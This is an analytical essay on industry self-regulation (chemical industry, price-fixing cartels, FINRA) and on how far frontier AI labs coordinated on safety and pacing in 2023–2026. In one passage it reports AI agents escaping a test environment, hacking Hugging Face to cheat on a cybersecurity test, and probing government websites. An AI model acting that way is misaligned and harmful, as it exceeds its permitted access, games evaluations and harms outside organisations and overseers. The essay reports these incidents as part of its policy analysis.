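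Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, has a better record on accidents than on pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants between 1988 and 2001, a 69 percent reduction. The paper's alternative method gives a much smaller figure, 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. A plausible reason the program did better on accidents is that an explosion destroys a firm's own equipment and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people.

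### What outside certification changed

*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes how campaigners tested the chemical industry's promise of openness in 1992 by telephoning 192 member plants with nine questions about safety and environmental policy. Only 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other members in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants could or would give the information the programme required.

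In 2002 the association decided to require outside certification. An industry official responded to King and Lenox's findings in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005 members had to hire independent auditors, and they have to renew their certificates every three years. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, members also had to report performance data, which the association published online.

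Third-party certification made no detectable difference to pollution or accidents at plants studied from 1996 to 2010. The pollution finding comes from *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), which compares members and non-members at 821 plants. The accident finding comes from Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, which covers 1,136 plants.

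Hiring an independent auditor achieved little by itself, possibly because the auditors were checking the wrong thing. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Management System Certification*, a firm gets its certificate by showing that its management system meets a technical specification and three codes. A plant can have all the right procedures and still pollute more than its neighbours. To explain the result on accidents, Li and colleagues suggest that plants may already have been following the safety rules in their own interest.

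### Price-fixing cartels

Price-fixing cartels are useful for studying how coalitions hold together because their members compete with one another, can gain by breaking the agreement and can't ask a court to enforce it. But cartels cheat their customers, and the longer they last, the more harm they do.

In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), Levenstein and Suslow studied 81 international cartels that US or EU authorities had successfully prosecuted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, ranging from 1 to 29. This average probably overstates how long cartels usually last, because authorities may never notice one that collapses within months.

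| What ended the cartel | Cartels | Average life (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition authorities caught it | 49 | 7.8 |
| A member confessed in return for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| Producers outside the cartel grew | 7 | 6.4 |
| Members cheated | 6 | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Cheating was much more common than these figures suggest, but most cartels tolerated a little of it. A third of them had agreed in advance how to correct it. In the vitamin A cartel, a firm that finished the year well over its quota had to buy vitamins from firms that had sold too little. Suppose a firm makes the vitamin for $7 a kilo and sells 10 kilos too many at the cartel price of $12, earning an extra $50. It then has to buy 10 kilos at $12 each to sell in place of its own, which costs $50 more than making them and cancels the gain. The rule also works when a firm oversells by accident, because nobody has to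 prove that it cheated.

In any given year, a cartel with a compensation scheme was 86 percent less likely to fall apart than a similar cartel without one. Cartels that relied on a trade association to run the agreement were 78 percent less likely to fall apart, though the authorities were more likely to catch them. The 19 percent of cartels that punished a member were about four times as likely to fall apart, but a cartel in trouble has more reason to punish, so this doesn't mean that punishment destroys cartels. Almost all of the cartels could threaten retaliation, and the stable ones seldom needed to carry it out. Compensation schemes may likewise seem more effective than they are, because firms need a fair amount of trust to set one up.

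About 80 percent of the cartels exchanged sales figures or other data to monitor one another. Levenstein and Suslow find no significant link between monitoring and survival, but so few cartels went without monitoring that the data can't show much about its value. Some cartels arranged the market so that cheating was easy to spot. Hoffmann-La Roche could follow its partner Takeda's vitamin B2 sales through Japan's export statistics because Takeda was the only member producing there. The cartonboard cartel sent its figures to a Swiss firm, Fides, which returned only industry totals. All 81 cartels also held meetings in person.

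The number of members made no detectable difference either, although theory predicts that large groups are harder to hold together. The sample includes only cartels that formed, which may hide the effect. But a cartel was more than three times as likely to fall apart if one of its members earned too little to cover its interest payments. Such a firm needs cash now and can't wait for the cartel's future profits.

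Levenstein and Suslow's earlier survey, *What determines cartel success?* (2006), concludes that new competitors and the need to renegotiate are bigger problems for cartels than cheating. Chinese producers raised their share of the world market for vitamin B6 from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993, and the cartel gave up the following year. Monsanto refused to join the cartel for methionine, an animal-feed additive, and kept growing until the cartel had little effect on prices. Rhône-Poulenc, a member, then reported the methionine cartel to the authorities but did not disclose another cartel, whose two members controlled their entire market.

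Disputes about terms could be just as damaging. In the pre-insulated pipe cartel, the market leader, ABB, started a price war after a smaller firm, Løgstør, rejected the terms ABB had proposed. Prices in major markets fell by 20 percent, but the firms kept meeting and the cartel survived. Shell reported the wax cartel in March 2005, a month after the cartel's members met in Hamburg and failed to agree on prices.

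### Stockbrokers and FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees about 3,300 US brokerage firms and more than 600,000 people who work for them. It is a private body funded by its members, but federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to belong. FINRA examines firms' records, tests and registers their brokers, and can fine, suspend or expel them. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest penalty at that time, and ordered it to pay its customers about $12.6 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its decisions.

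FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), began as a voluntary body in 1939 under a law passed the year before. Its members could refuse to give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so a firm that stayed out had to trade on the same terms as the general public. This worked like the members' refusal to deal with outsiders in the ten-lab example, except that Congress had authorised it. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all brokers.

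Compulsory membership did not stop members from acting together against their customers. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, which the NASD owned, avoided quoting many shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and earned the dealers more on each trade. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz exposed the pattern in 1994. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police the dealers, and the NASD reorganised to separate its regulatory work from running the market.

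Removing bad brokers has been difficult too. Egan, Matvos and Seru's *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) found that 7 percent of US financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

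### What the lasting coalitions had in common

| | INPO | Responsible Care | Cartels | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can a firm stay out?** | Hardly, because of insurance | Yes | Yes | No, by law |
| **Who checks?** | INPO staff and other operators | The firm itself, and outside auditors since 2005 | Members, sometimes a trade association or accountant | FINRA's examiners |
| **Cost of defection** | Bad grade, higher premiums, possible shutdown | Very little | Retaliation by other members | Fines, suspension, expulsion |
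| **Government's role** | Regulates plants separately | Regulates pollution and safety separately | Prosecutes members | Oversees FINRA |

How long a coalition lasts is a poor measure of its cohesion. Responsible Care has survived for more than 35 years, but for much of that time it had few requirements that a firm could fail to meet. INPO and FINRA have also lasted for decades, while imposing requirements that some members would rather have avoided. Both can examine a firm without relying on what it says about itself, and each has the backing of a federal agency.

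In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King also finds that effective programmes use an outside threat, often from government, to discipline members, and that they check compliance impartially. They also give members a forum to negotiate new rules as conditions change. Cartels needed such a forum too, since many broke up when circumstances changed and members could not agree on new terms.

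Checks and penalties seem to depend on each other. The chemical industry added outside auditors but not much of a penalty, and its members' emissions and accidents did not noticeably change. A penalty is also of little use if nobody can tell which members broke the rules. When both are in place, a coalition may rarely have to use its harshest penalty. INPO, for example, made two referrals to the NRC in its first two decades. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of checks and penalties from those of everything else that differed between the industries, including how fiercely the firms competed.

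### How far the comparison extends to AI

American utilities mostly had regional monopolies when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so one could lend its best engineers to inspect another without fear of losing customers to it. An engineer lent by OpenAI to inspect Google might learn enough to help OpenAI overtake Google. The labs could use independent inspectors instead, but would still have to trust them with commercial secrets.

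The oil industry had similar difficulties after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, when a presidential commission considered an oil-industry version of INPO. Oil & Gas Journal pointed out that oil companies were more fragmented than nuclear operators, used more varied technology, and had to worry about trade secrets and competition law. The commission's co-chair, William Reilly, said that any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). The commission wanted an independent body, but in 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety within its lobbying group, the American Petroleum Institute.

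AI also changes faster than nuclear power. A reactor may run for decades, so inspectors who visit every two years see much the same machine. Between two such visits, a lab can train and release several models, and an agreed test can become too easy within months. Inspectors would need to be at the lab almost continuously, and whoever writes the standards would need the authority to update them without every member's approval.

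The method that worked best for cartels, having members compensate their rivals after selling too much, would be hard for AI labs to copy if a lead could be decisive. A vitamin producer could compensate its rivals by buying from them, but a lab that has secretly trained a stronger model can't give back what it has learned. It could give its rivals computing time, which would help them catch up but would also speed up the race. Like a cartel member close to bankruptcy, a lab that expects to win outright within a year has little reason to value future cooperation.

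Nuclear operators could cooperate without agreeing on the chance of another meltdown, because they had all seen what one accident did to their industry. AI labs have had no accident that persuaded all of them to cooperate, but they could create some of the same common interest by sharing the cost of accidents. Suppose five labs agree to split equally the cost of any damage one of them causes, up to a total of $10 billion, so that each might have to pay $2 billion. A lab that puts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident at 10 percent expects to pay $200 million a year, and has a strong reason to want the others inspected. A lab that puts the chance at 1 percent expects to pay only $20 million a year, so it may be willing to join but will care much less about inspections. The agreement could not cover a disaster that destroyed the labs themselves.

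Newcomers can also make a coalition harder to sustain. The vitamin B6 producers could not keep out Chinese competitors and lost about half the market in two years. Nuclear operators in the United States are better protected, because nobody can run a plant without a licence from the NRC. AI labs that held back could lose customers to outsiders as quickly as the vitamin producers did. But frontier AI requires large numbers of advanced chips, which gives governments and chipmakers more control over who can enter.

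By law, brokers must belong to FINRA to trade with the public, so newcomers have to join and expelled members have to stop trading with the public. A lab that left a voluntary AI body modelled on FINRA could keep training models. Regulators would also find it harder to expel one of a handful of frontier labs than one of 3,300 brokers, because many more customers would depend on the lab.

INPO, Responsible Care and FINRA regulate how their members work, and none was set up to slow their members' growth. Nuclear operators became both safer and more productive. INPO is therefore a better precedent for protecting models from theft or sharing reports of near misses than for pacing. The cartels did restrict how much their members sold, but this raised prices, and each member shared in the profits. Labs that paced together would save some money on training, but unless they saved more than they lost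 in sales, they would lack the reward that kept cartel members together.

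## How far did the AI labs act together from 2023 to 2026?

Between 2023 and 2026 the frontier labs agreed several times on how each should check its own models, but never on how fast to build them. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026, but they did so separately.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including a promise to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). AllSides' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) pointed out that some of the commitments involved outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account.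 Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Musk's xAI, which had launched in July, was in neither group. The leading labs already tested their models before release, so signing required little change from them.

Five days after the first commitments, four of the seven companies announced the Frontier Model Forum. The founders and several philanthropists put more than $10 million into a fund for safety research, and Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. This information protects the labs that receive it, which gives members a reason to take part, but the Forum has no power to inspect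 their models.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including xAI and China's Zhipu AI, made a stricter promise. Each would publish the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company chose its own level and judged for itself whether a model had reached it, and neither the governments at the summit nor the other signatories could overrule its decisions.

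### Hassabis's proposal and the summer's break-ins

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for frontier AI, modeled on FINRA, which regulates US brokers. It would test advanced models before release. Industry would fund it, the government would oversee it, and independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would staff it, according to Scripps News. A company would be subject to it if its models reached certain technical benchmarks, so a lab could not avoid oversight by declining to join.

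Some critics thought this was far too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, objected that the body would judge whether models were dangerous without any plan for dealing with those that were. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this and similar complaints in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. The objection to the essay is fair, although a body closely modeled on FINRA might have had the power to fine or suspend a lab.

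Others did not want such a body at all. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was reportedly considering a regulator on these lines that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but Mark Zuckerberg phoned Trump that summer to advise against the idea, according to a Politico report cited by Scripps News. Well before this, at a Paris conference in June 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. Their dispute was about how dangerous the technology is and who should be allowed to build it, and it doesn't show that Huang opposed the standards body.

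Over the same summer, four labs disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI announced its case on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September, according to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked the AI startup Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

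Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Nuclear operators reasoned similarly after Three Mile Island, but they also had to help pay for one another's accidents. The other labs lost some public trust but very little money because of OpenAI's break-in.

### Nine hours in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September 2026. Musk wrote that "Dario is right" an hour later, and Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m. (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk's support was the least expected, because he had stayed out of the industry's other recent calls for a slowdown. But he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in March 2023, less than four months before he launched xAI.

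Under Amodei's plan, labs would first admit embedded evaluators. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China's. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between labs would be legally difficult without government support.

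His rivals committed to even less. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Hassabis supported the general direction but said the details needed work. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk's three words contained no policy.

Hassabis also had less authority over Google's models than in July. On 5 August he became chair of DeepMind and handed its leadership to his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* reports that Google wanted to catch up with its rivals and that its co-founder Sergey Brin had urged DeepMind to move faster. Hassabis's endorsement was therefore weaker evidence of what Google would do than Altman's was of what OpenAI would do.

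Altman explained his position further a few days later. He expected progress to remain rapid, and said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that a step is safe enough to take, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.) He hoped other labs would do the same without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed "deliberate pacing".

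A lab that gave its endorsement risked only embarrassment if it ignored its own words. Admitting evaluators is a bigger commitment. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and a lab would have to trust them with its secrets. OpenAI had also put off its stock market listing.

No outside authority backed the September agreement. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that within three days Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax". The same article points out a tension in Amodei's plan, which would have the United States slow down while using chip controls to widen its lead over China. Amodei had partly answered this by saying that American labs could slow down only by as much as their lead allowed. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for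 the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was either a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season stunt.

### A standards body without the government

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had begun discussing a joint standards body before Amodei's essay appeared, with Hassabis's July proposal as the starting point. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). People familiar with the discussions told CNN that the talks would continue with or without the Trump administration.

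By 24 September, when The Information described the plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, the labs had dropped federal oversight from the proposal. Hassabis had wanted the government to oversee the body, and the labs had at first wanted this too. Stan recounts that they dropped it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The Authority would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents and would certify outside auditors, whereas Hassabis's body would have tested models itself.

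Certification could still be useful, because if six labs each hire an auditor and nobody agrees on what auditors should check, their reports will be hard to compare. But unlike FINRA, the Authority would have no law requiring Meta or xAI to join, and nobody has set out what it could do to a member that broke its rules.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told CNN in September that the labs had "no consensus" on standards and should meet at once to work some out with the government. Johnson had his own reasons for saying so, since members of Congress were pressing him to act before the midterm elections. When reporters asked about progress, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said only that the company was talking to outside organisations about possible standards and would have more to share in the coming months. Bill Gates said that self-regulation would not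 be enough for AI.

The Authority does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. One news aggregator says it has, but The Information and Stan give only a target of late 2026 or early 2027, and neither reports that any lab has accepted an obligation under it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, two weeks after calling fear of AI a hoax, Trump hosted the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed, accepting internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The leaders of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and two Palantir executives attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times. The signatories therefore included xAI, which is outside the Frontier Model Forum, but not Forum members Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft does not necessarily reject joint pledges in general, because it later signed the Dumfries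 House Principles.

The first sentence of the Accord makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which sets no limit on how capable a model may be or how quickly a lab may improve it. The reporter Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories have no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, although they promised to meet regularly to develop standards.

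These mild terms probably explain why Zuckerberg signed. He had reportedly lobbied against a standards body that could have tested Meta's models, but under the Accord Meta chooses its own auditor and writes its own controls. He called the Accord "a significant positive step". The models of voluntary agreements predict this trade-off between strict terms and wide membership. The three labs planning the Authority may get stricter rules without Meta and xAI, while the Accord includes both but requires much less of them.

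Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no law enforces it. Its text allows governments to turn the measures into law later. A lab that signed had to pay for an auditor and give up some of its directors' time. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so the outside auditor was probably a bigger change for the other signatories.

The signatories met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and set deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review its compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

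The deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has acted, for example by hiring an auditor by the end of the year. They are much less useful for judging the quality of the work, because the companies still have to decide what to monitor. The controls are supposed to track models' alignment in certain "critical areas", but the signatories have not fully defined these, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). The deadlines are also no more binding than the Accord itself, and a company could meet all of them with a narrow list of critical areas and a low internal standard.

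### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November, three days before that meeting, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan for shared limits. Neither wanted development to stop. Both wanted labs to prove that their safeguards were good enough before going beyond certain levels of capability, but they differed on who should decide.

Amodei wanted a law under which government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models and could block their training or release. This proposal went well beyond the Accord he had signed two months earlier. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line that Mowshowitz quotes with approval.

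Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles for standards that labs would share. The first would limit how intelligent AI can become relative to people, with the limits rising as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second would require a lab to show that it has sufficient safeguards before its models pass each new threshold. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

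OpenAI's plan doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which Pachocki has conceded is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures on its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. In a post that appears in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

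Altman welcomed a federal framework in September, and on 23 September he called for national and international standards at the UN Security Council, so it would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI opposes regulation. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure. The two plans could fit together, with labs developing the measurements and a law enforcing the thresholds. But a lab that accepted only OpenAI's plan could change its mind later without a penalty, and Anthropic does not yet have such a law to rely on.

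### What each lab paused alone

OpenAI and Anthropic had already given up some time by then.

| | What stopped | What carried on | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, August** | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. | Smaller training runs and tests, and some work on its Astra models in secured systems | The Hugging Face break-in, and early signs that Astra might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks |
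| **OpenAI, September** | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Not stated, but the pause covered only the most capable models | Agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways |
| **Anthropic, November** | The initial training of its next flagship model, until at least January, and the general release of new advanced models | Use of new AI models in research on later ones, after a 14-day wait | A higher safety standard, with no particular incident behind it |

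The August details come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. This continues for as long as the monitoring does, so it may eventually become a greater burden than a two-week pause. Despite these safeguards, OpenAI paused training in September for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns.

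As part of the delay to its next model, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Six weeks is a substantial delay by the industry's standards. Amodei said the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay could use up almost half of a three-month lead.

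The delay looks smaller when measured against Anthropic's own speed. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, a year with a six-week delay would still produce about 92 weeks of progress at the old rate ((52 − 6) × 2). The loss may be even smaller, since only one stage of training was delayed. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also kept releasing new versions of its Mythos and Fable models in the months before the announcement.

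Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay. A one-day rise can have many causes, but this is some evidence against the fear that investors will punish any lab that slows down.

Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced comparable safety pauses. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's acceleration. Google delayed its flagship Gemini model by two months that summer because it lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding, not for safety. Outsiders can have trouble telling these two kinds of delay apart.

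### Convergence or cheap statements?

The labs' positions moved closer together in 2026. Musk and Altman publicly accepted that development should slow down, and Meta, whose chief executive had opposed a standards body, agreed to outside audits. The labs supported a general direction in September, and by December they had more specific terms, with dates. OpenAI published figures it considered commercially sensitive, and two labs postponed work they wanted to do.

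The sceptical reading is that the labs said what suited them at the time. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose. In September the midterm elections were seven weeks away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing the race. Karpf grants that Amodei may be sincere but doubts that the industry should police itself.

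The pauses are better evidence of a lab's willingness to pace than the endorsements, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a lab is willing to pace if others do. A willing lab would endorse Amodei's essay 95 percent of the time and an unwilling one 80 percent of the time, because endorsing it is popular and requires no sacrifice. An endorsement should therefore raise the rival's estimate only to 54 percent. Now suppose a willing lab would accept a six-week delay half the time and an unwilling lab only 10 percent of the time. A delay should raise the estimate from 50 to 83 percent. In the stag hunt between two labs described earlier, pacing became worthwhile once a lab was more than two thirds sure that its rival would pace too, so only the delay could change the rival's decision.

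This depends on how often an unwilling lab would delay for its own reasons. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company and probed government websites, and even a lab that intended to race would want to prevent a repeat. If an unwilling lab would have paused 40 percent of the time, the estimate rises only to 56 percent. Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence of willingness because no incident forced it. But Anthropic also had some reasons of its own, since securing its models against theft protects its business.

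Sacks's dare to OpenAI and Anthropic is another test, set before anyone knew the result. Both companies did slow some of their work without waiting for a law, so his charge that they talked about pacing only to seek regulatory capture looks weaker than it did in September. However, he challenged only two companies, and a coalition needs more than two.

Overall, the labs converged on what a responsible company should do internally, but much less on how fast to develop AI. Cohesion on speed would mean that a lab delayed a model against its own preference because the other labs, or a body they had set up, asked it to. None of the 2026 pauses happened this way.

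## Do labs keep shared safety promises, and can rivals check?

Since 2023 the labs have made many public promises about testing, security and openness, but they have not promised one another to slow down. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories on how well they kept their promises to the Biden White House, including Apple, which joined in July 2024.

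Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which they took word for word from the text. A company got a point for each indicator if, by the end of 2024, it had published enough evidence that it had done what it promised. They ignored leaks and press reports, so a company's score depended on what it chose to disclose.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent. These six include the companies with the most advanced models, so they might have scored just as well without the Forum.

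Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights from theft, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the sixteen, including Meta and Nvidia, got zero. But a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no published evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company may also have good reason to keep its security measures secret, and some of the sixteen mostly don't build their own models.

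Companies made a stricter set of promises at the Seoul summit in 2024, with safety frameworks due by February 2025. That month the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept them. Meta and xAI both appear in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of companies that have published safety frameworks, so a company could publish one and still fall short. Neither source covers 2026.

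### Broken promises and vague ones

Vague wording can make it unclear whether a lab has broken a safety promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, once required a round of tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished the latest round three days late, which was a trivial breach. It had also replaced some of the tests named in the policy without updating the policy, and the wording left it unclear whether that was allowed. The next version of the policy resolved the ambiguity and extended the interval to six months.

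In one of the White House commitments, by contrast, companies promised to empower their "trust and safety teams". A company could halve such a team and still claim to have kept the promise. The commitments of July 2023 also applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. A company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could keep releasing models without the promises ever applying to it.

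Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that companies report on their progress, perhaps six months after signing. Companies may resist specific commitments because it is easier to accuse them of breaking one. But when a promise is vague, a low score is only weak evidence of defection, and a high score is only weak evidence of cohesion.

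### Clauses that depend on rivals

A lab can also change its promise openly, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise this commitment if other developers did not make similar ones.

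Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company writes of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations, the first two of which concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it accompanies a doubling in the pace of AI progress that probably comes from automated research.

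| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
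| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay when several labs are closely matched and one of them is careless. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. In November 2026, it delayed training its next model while its main rivals were not far behind.

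On 15 April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that lets it relax its own safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another lab has developed or released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI must announce the adjustment publicly, ensure that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

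The clause may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, but by August it was rewriting the framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In late September, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and was still working on a framework to make them standard practice.

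### Protection for careful labs, or an excuse?

Anthropic defends its change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one lab paused to add safeguards while the others carried on, the labs with the weakest protections would determine how fast the field moves, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. The careful lab would be in the same position as a lab that paces alone in the stag hunt. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

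An unconditional promise is also of little use to rivals if they expect the lab to drop it once it becomes hard to keep. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a lab to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But GovAI also fears that other companies will treat Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic, which appear in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, include the loss of its unilateral commitments.

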